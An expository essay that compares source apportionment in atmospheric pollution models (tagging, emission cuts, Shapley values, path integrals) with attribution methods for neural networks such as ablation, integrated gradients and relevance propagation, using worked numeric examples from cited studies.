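Researchers can validate a method by mixing material from known sources in known proportions and checking whether the method recovers those proportions. Like a planted watermark, this artificial mixture provides a known right answer. A fresh mixture tests only the step that separates the sources, because nothing in it has decayed. To test a correction for decay, researchers would also have to age part of the mixture and compare it with the rest.

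Laboratories also add a known amount of labelled tracer to each sample. Zhou and colleagues used levoglucosan in which deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, replaced some of the ordinary hydrogen. If the instrument detects only part of the labelled tracer, the researchers can correct for the loss. But the labelled molecules never travelled through the air, so the researchers can't use them to measure how much levoglucosan decayed there.

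For nitrate, researchers can measure the enrichment factor by incubating soil and then test it in a field. *Deciphering Soil Nitrogen Biogeochemical Processes Using Nitrogen and Oxygen Stable Isotopes*, a Purdue University thesis, did this in a small field with underground drains. It accounted for the nitrogen from rain, dust, fertiliser and soil, and measured the nitrate and chloride leaving through the drains. Such a budget gives an estimate of the loss that doesn't depend on isotopes, so if the enrichment factor is wrong, the isotope-based estimate should disagree with it.

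Varying the numbers in a formula is a weaker check. Li and colleagues changed the slope of 0.18 by up to 20%, and the estimated share of fine particles from burning stayed between 10.7% and 11.0%. But at the ratios measured in Changzhou and Ho Chi Minh City, about two-thirds of $x$ comes from the constant 0.08. Changing the slope by 20% therefore changes $x$ by only about 6%, so the stable estimate is weak evidence that the formula suits the site.

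### Decayed tracers and erased signals

Levoglucosan resembles the output of L0H2, the attention head whose signal later heads mostly erase. The error in both cases comes from measuring a signal at one point and assuming it is the same at another. A chemist who measures the levoglucosan that is left underestimates the source, whereas a direct score overestimates a head's effect on the output because it is computed from what the head originally wrote.

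A chemical tracer or an attention head's output may also change form instead of vanishing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the tracer levoglucosan accounts for 15% to 46% of the formic acid that forms in ageing wildfire plumes. Similarly, a later MLP can turn a head's output into something that a direct score no longer attributes to the head.

The comparison fails for measuring the loss. Researchers can send the same smoke through the same weather with the chemistry switched off only in a simulation, but they can run the equivalent experiment on an actual network. Janiak and colleagues did this by hiding L0H2's output from the heads that erase it. They could read every intermediate value exactly and didn't need a formula fitted to other places or an assumption that the signal decays at a steady rate. That assumption would describe a network poorly, since later layers can erase a signal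 on one prompt and amplify it on another.

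## Tagging pollution sources compared with switching them off

A computer simulation of the atmosphere avoids the problem of lost tracers, because its users know every emission and can follow every reaction. They still have to decide how much of the pollution belongs to each source, and there are two common methods. The first is to label each source's emissions, follow the labels through the chemistry, and count how much of the final pollutant carries each label. Atmospheric scientists call this tagging, and they call the amount carrying a source's label that source's contribution. The second is to run the simulation again with the source switched off or reduced. The resulting change in pollution is the source's impact.

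The two agree if the concentration $C$ is a linear function of the emissions $E_1, E_2, E_3$:

$$C = C_0 + P_1E_1 + P_2E_2 + P_3E_3$$

With constant coefficients $P$, source 1 contributes $P_1E_1$, and switching it off lowers the concentration by the same amount. This holds for particles that don't react in the air. But many pollutants form only when emissions from different sources react with each other, and then a source's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of switching it off.

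### An example with three sources

Clappier, Belis and colleagues (2017) give a simple example in *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis*, with amounts in moles (a mole is a fixed number of molecules). The residential sector emits 100 of particles and 50 of nitrogen dioxide. Industry emits 100 of particles and 50 of sulphur dioxide. Agriculture emits only ammonia (150). One mole of nitrogen dioxide reacts with one of ammonia to form one of ammonium nitrate, and one mole of sulphur dioxide reacts with two of ammonia to form one of ammonium sulphate. Both products are particles. When all three sectors are active, there is exactly enough ammonia for both reactions, so the total is 100 + 100 + 50 + 50 = 300 moles of particles.

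| Method | Residential | Agricultural | Industrial | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 138.7 | 24.9 | 136.4 | 300 |
| Switching the source off | 150 | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| Switching the source on alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Shapley value (added calculation) | 125 | 50 | 125 | 300 |

The first three rows are from Clappier and colleagues. The Shapley values aren't in their paper, but they follow from its totals for every combination of sectors.

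Tagging credits each source with the mass it supplied to the new particles. Nitrate makes up about 78% of the mass of ammonium nitrate, so the residential sector gets 38.7 of those 50 units in addition to its own 100. Industry gets 36.4 of the 50 units of ammonium sulphate, and agriculture gets the rest of both, about 25 units. Switching agriculture off lowers the total by 100, about four times its tagged contribution, because neither reaction can happen without ammonia. If agriculture were the only source, it would produce no particles, because its ammonia would have nothing to react with.

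#### Interaction terms

The sums of 400 and 200 differ from 300 because of interactions between the sectors. For the residential (R) and agricultural (A) sectors, starting from clean air, the interaction term is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone:

$$\hat{C}_{RA} = \Delta C_{RA} - \Delta C_R - \Delta C_A = 150 - 100 - 0 = 50$$

Agriculture and industry have the same interaction of 50. Adding both to the sum of 200 gives the full 300.

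The interactions are negative when sources are removed from the polluted air. Removing the residential sector lowers the total by 150 and removing agriculture lowers it by 100, but removing both lowers it by only 200. The separate reductions both include the same 50 units of ammonium nitrate, so the interaction is 200 − 250 = −50.

Clappier and colleagues argue that an interaction can't belong to a single source, so they don't accept impacts as contributions. But tagging also has to assign interactions to sources. Tagging and the Shapley value both give each sector what it produces alone, plus part of each interaction of 50. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally between its two sectors, while tagging splits it by mass. If tagging used ion counts instead of mass, agriculture's contribution would rise from 24.9 to 58.3 with no change in the chemistry, because ammonium sulphate has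 two ammonium ions for each sulphate ion.

### Sources that replace each other

In a second version of the example, agriculture emits only 100 units of ammonia, which is too little for both reactions, and the total falls to about 267. Tagging attributes 124.2 of this to industry, but switching industry off lowers the total by only 116.6. Industry's own 100 particles and 33.3 units of ammonium sulphate disappear. The freed ammonia then reacts with leftover nitrogen dioxide to make 16.7 more units of ammonium nitrate. This partial compensation resembles self-repair in a language model.

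The size of the cut matters as well. Halving industrial emissions lowers the total by about 42. Doubling that predicts a fall of 83 for a complete shutdown, but the fall is 116.6. The first half of the cut does less because the ammonia it frees reacts with nitrogen dioxide, which needs only half as much ammonia per unit of particles. Once all the nitrogen dioxide has reacted, further cuts free ammonia that has nothing left to react with. Clappier and colleagues therefore warn that an impact is valid only for the exact reduction simulated.

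The impact thus tends to be larger than the contribution when sources depend on each other, as with ammonia and nitrogen dioxide, and smaller when one can replace another.

### Ozone and the tangent

Ozone near the ground forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides (NOx) and carbon compounds, including volatile organic compounds (VOCs). Adding NOx produces much more ozone where NOx is scarce, but has little effect or reduces ozone where NOx is plentiful.

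Suppose ozone production depends on total NOx $x$ as $P(x) = 10x/(1+x)$, and four sources emit one unit each. Then $x = 4$ and production is 8. Tagging attributes a quarter of this, or 2, to each source. On a graph of production against NOx, this is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. The effect of a small cut, per unit of NOx, is the slope of the tangent at that point, which is 0.4. Switching off one source lowers production from 8 to 7.5, so its impact is 0.5.

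Grewe, Tsati and Hoor (2010), in *On the attribution of contributions of atmospheric trace gases to emissions*, identified two errors in using such impacts as contributions. The first comes from treating a curve as a straight line around the current point. A smaller cut, such as 5%, can reduce this error, and in the example it moves the result from 0.5 towards the tangent's 0.4. The second is that the impacts don't add up to the total, whatever the size of the cut. The four tangent estimates in the example add up to 1.6, not 8. In the paper's simplified chemical systems, the errors could reach a factor of 2.

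#### Road traffic and ships

In *Revisiting the contribution of land transport and shipping emissions to tropospheric ozone*, Mertens, Grewe and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods in a single global model. They tagged ten kinds of source, then cut land transport emissions by 5% and multiplied the change in ozone by 20 to estimate the effect of removing them entirely. In regions with large emissions, this estimate was much smaller than the amount of ozone attributed to land transport by tagging, by up to a factor of 4 in Europe.

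To explain this, they extended the tangent back to zero NOx and divided its height there by the actual production:

$$\Gamma = \frac{P(x) - x\,P'(x)}{P(x)}$$

$\Gamma$ is 0 when the tangent goes through the origin and the two methods agree, and 1 when a small cut in NOx doesn't change production. The example above has $\Gamma = 0.8$, so the tangent estimate is a fifth of the tagged share. Mertens and colleagues found values of 0.9 for Europe, 0.6 for South-east Asia, 0.4 for North Africa and 0.3 for South America. They describe impact and contribution as almost equal in South America, which overstates the agreement, since the tangent estimate there is only 70% of the tagged share.

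A $\Gamma$ of 0.9 would imply a tenfold difference for Europe, more than the factor of 4 they found. This is probably because $\Gamma$ describes ozone production within the region, while the air over Europe also contains ozone from less saturated places.

The choice of method also changes estimates of how much ozone from land transport warms the climate. With the same model and emissions, tagging gave 92 milliwatts per square metre and the scaled 5% cut gave 24. Mertens and colleagues conclude that earlier estimates of around 50 were too low because they relied on impacts. Those estimates may have been too low as measures of the contribution, but earlier simulations that removed road traffic entirely gave between 24 and 54, so 92 would probably be a poor forecast of the effect of eliminating traffic emissions.

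#### Different ways of tagging ozone

Tagging ozone doesn't give a unique answer either, because each ozone-producing reaction involves both NOx and a carbon compound. The method that Mertens and colleagues used gives half the credit to each. If a source supplies a fraction $n$ of the reactive nitrogen and a fraction $v$ of the hydrocarbons, its share of the ozone from such a reaction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(n + v)$$

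If a ship supplied 20% of the nitrogen and 2% of the hydrocarbons, a method that tags both would attribute 11% of the ozone to it, while a method that tags only NOx would attribute 20%. In *Ozone source attribution in polluted European areas during summer 2017*, Kilian, Grewe and colleagues (2024) found that sectors that emit a lot of NOx but few VOCs get a lower share when the method accounts for both.

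*Understanding the effect of international ship NOx emissions on surface O3 concentration* (Nalam, Mertens and colleagues, August 2026) compared all three methods for international shipping. Across ten land regions of the northern hemisphere, ships accounted for about 10% of surface ozone with NOx tagging, 7.7% with combined tagging and 2.3% with a scaled cut in emissions. The study used a different model for each method. The ship emissions were the same, but the weather data and some of the other emissions differed, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

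Their other experiment is less open to this objection. They cut ship NOx by 15% in the two models with tagging and tracked the tagged ozone. The ozone tagged to ships fell 2.5 to 5 times as much as total ozone, because other sources produced more ozone when ships emitted less, which made up for 60% to 80% of the loss.

### The path-integral method and integrated gradients

Dunker (2015), in *Path-integral method for the source apportionment of photochemical pollutants*, divides the difference between two simulations among the sources. The base case has all the emissions, and the background case might have only natural ones. Let $\lambda_m$ scale the emissions of source $m$ from 0 in the background case to 1 in the base case. For a path $P$ between the two cases, the contribution of source $m$ to the concentration $c$ is

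$$S_m = \int_P \frac{\partial c}{\partial \lambda_m}\, d\lambda_m$$

The simplest path increases all the emissions together, so that every $\lambda_m$ equals the same number $u$. If source $m$ emits $e'_m$ in the background case and $e_m$ in the base case, the chain rule gives $\partial c/\partial\lambda_m = (e_m - e'_m)\,\partial c/\partial e_m$, and therefore

$$S_m = (e_m - e'_m)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial c\big(e' + u(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_m}\, du$$

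This is the same integral as integrated gradients, with the emissions as the inputs, the background case as the baseline, and the concentration as the output. Dunker published it two years before Sundararajan and colleagues published integrated gradients. The two differ only in what counts as an input. One scaling factor can cover a source's emissions of many chemicals at many times, and $S_m$ is then the sum of the integrated-gradients scores for all those emissions.

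The method has the same completeness property, which Dunker used to check the accuracy of the integration. In a simplified model of city air, three or four well-placed points along the path were enough, far fewer than neural networks usually need. Chemical concentrations probably change more smoothly along the path than the output of a network with many ReLUs does.

#### Choosing a path

Dunker also tried paths that aren't straight. On the straight path, road vehicles contributed the most ozone for most of the simulation, followed by other vehicles and machinery. On a path that represents cutting VOCs first and NOx later, the total to be divided was the same, but industry contributed the most, road vehicles fell to third, and fuel combustion had a negative contribution.

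Dunker treats each path as a strategy for reducing emissions, so once the authorities have decided what to cut and when, only one set of contributions applies. With a neural network, there is rarely such a plan to determine the path. The baseline also has a clearer meaning for air pollution than for images, because scientists can estimate what air would be like with only natural emissions.

A path can also remove the sources one at a time, which requires no gradients. Averaging the results over every possible order of removal gives the Shapley values.

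In the first example from Clappier and colleagues, all three sectors grow together along the straight path used by integrated gradients, so there is exactly enough ammonia at every point. Slightly more ammonia would produce no extra particles, but slightly less would produce fewer, so the slope is different for increases and decreases. Agriculture's integrated-gradients score would be 0 if it emitted a little more than 150 and nearly 100 if it emitted a little less. In both cases, its Shapley value would stay close to 50 and its tagged contribution close to 25. Integrated gradients is unstable in the same way for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ when the two inputs are nearly equal.

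### Counterparts in neural networks

Most of the procedures for pollution have a close counterpart in a network.

| Pollution model | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Switch one source off | Occlusion or ablation |
| Switch one source on alone | Restore one component in a damaged run |
| Make a small cut and scale up the result | Gradient times input, or attribution patching |
| Increase all emissions together and integrate | Integrated gradients |
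| Average over all orders of adding sources | Shapley values |
| Tag the emissions | Relevance propagation (only a partial match) |

Relevance propagation resembles tagging because it divides a total at each step by a fixed rule. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between attention weights and values, much as combined tagging splits its total equally between nitrogen and carbon. CP-LRP is more like tagging only NOx.

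Direct scores for attention heads are more like crediting ammonium nitrate to the reaction that formed it than like tagging, which credits it to homes and farms.

#### What tagging follows

Tagging works best for matter that chemistry conserves. A nitrogen atom from an exhaust pipe may pass through several compounds, but it remains one atom in one place at a time, so adding up tagged atoms has a physical meaning.

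A neural network has no conserved quantity like the mass of a pollutant. Ten later components can read the same vector without using any of it up, a layer can multiply a signal by 100, and a bias can add something that came from no input. In relevance propagation, the total relevance stays the same only because the rule requires it, and another rule could divide that total differently.

Tagged ozone is somewhere in between. Ozone contains only oxygen, so its tag shows which emissions took part in making it, not where its atoms came from. Dunker points out that such methods need assumptions beyond the chemistry. They also often allow only positive contributions, although NOx can suppress ozone. The z-plus rule has the same restriction, and a method restricted this way cannot show that a source lowered the total.

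Clappier and colleagues note that scientists can help check a pollution simulation by comparing its tagged contributions with estimates based on measurements of real air. Relevance propagation has no equivalent check, because nobody can collect a sample of a network's output and analyse what it is made of.

### Matching the method to the question

Atmospheric scientists broadly agree that contributions and impacts measure different things. Kilian and colleagues write that impacts are unsuitable for dividing existing ozone among its sources, and that contributions can't be used to tell how ozone would respond to a change in emissions. Yet people often use one in place of the other. Grewe (2013), in *A generalized tagging method*, observes that most studies of road traffic's contribution to climate change had relied on changing the emissions. Planners often make the opposite mistake and use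 tagging to decide which emissions to cut.

Thunis, Clappier and Pirovano (2020) wrote *Source apportionment to support air quality management practices* as a guide for European authorities that have to draw up air quality plans. They consider it essential for this purpose that a source's number reflect how pollution changes when its emissions change. They therefore recommend impacts for pollutants that form through non-linear chemistry, with tagging at most as a supplement. Either method is suitable for pollutants that behave linearly.

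They prefer to simulate cuts small enough that the impacts of separate sources still add up, although the results are of little use for predicting the effects of larger cuts. They also warn against reading a pie chart of contributions as a forecast. If a source has a 30% slice, halving its emissions won't necessarily lower the pollution by 15%. In the first example above, agriculture has by far the smallest slice, about 8%, yet removing its ammonia would eliminate a third of the particles.

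Mertens and colleagues recommend using both methods together, with tags in every simulation. They imagine a city region where four sources emit equal amounts of NOx and ozone production is saturated. Cutting land transport emissions first raises ozone slightly, cutting shipping next changes nothing, and cutting industry third lowers ozone a great deal. The third cut works only because of the first two, and would have had almost no effect if it had come first. Measuring impact alone would still attribute the whole reduction to industry. The tags show each source's contribution shrinking when its emissions fall, while the contributions of sources that haven't yet been cut grow.

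This is a good reason to record more than the latest impact. Mertens and colleagues go further and suggest that tagged shares can put pressure on sources that haven't reduced their emissions. Using the shares this way requires a view about fairness, because they depend on how the method divides credit between nitrogen and carbon.

Clappier and colleagues advise checking for non-linearity in two ways before choosing a method. The first check is whether the effects of removing sources separately add up to the effect of removing them together. The second is whether halving a cut halves its effect. A system can pass one check and fail the other. In their first example, each source's impact is proportional to the size of the cut, but the separate impacts add up to 400 instead of 300. When a system passes both checks, or comes close, the choice of method matters little. They cite evidence that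 near-linearity is often realistic for yearly averages of pollution, though less so for single days.

Both checks work equally well on a neural network. The capped output $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ fails the first check when both inputs equal 1, which three altered runs are enough to show. Single removals therefore can't serve as shares of the output in that case.
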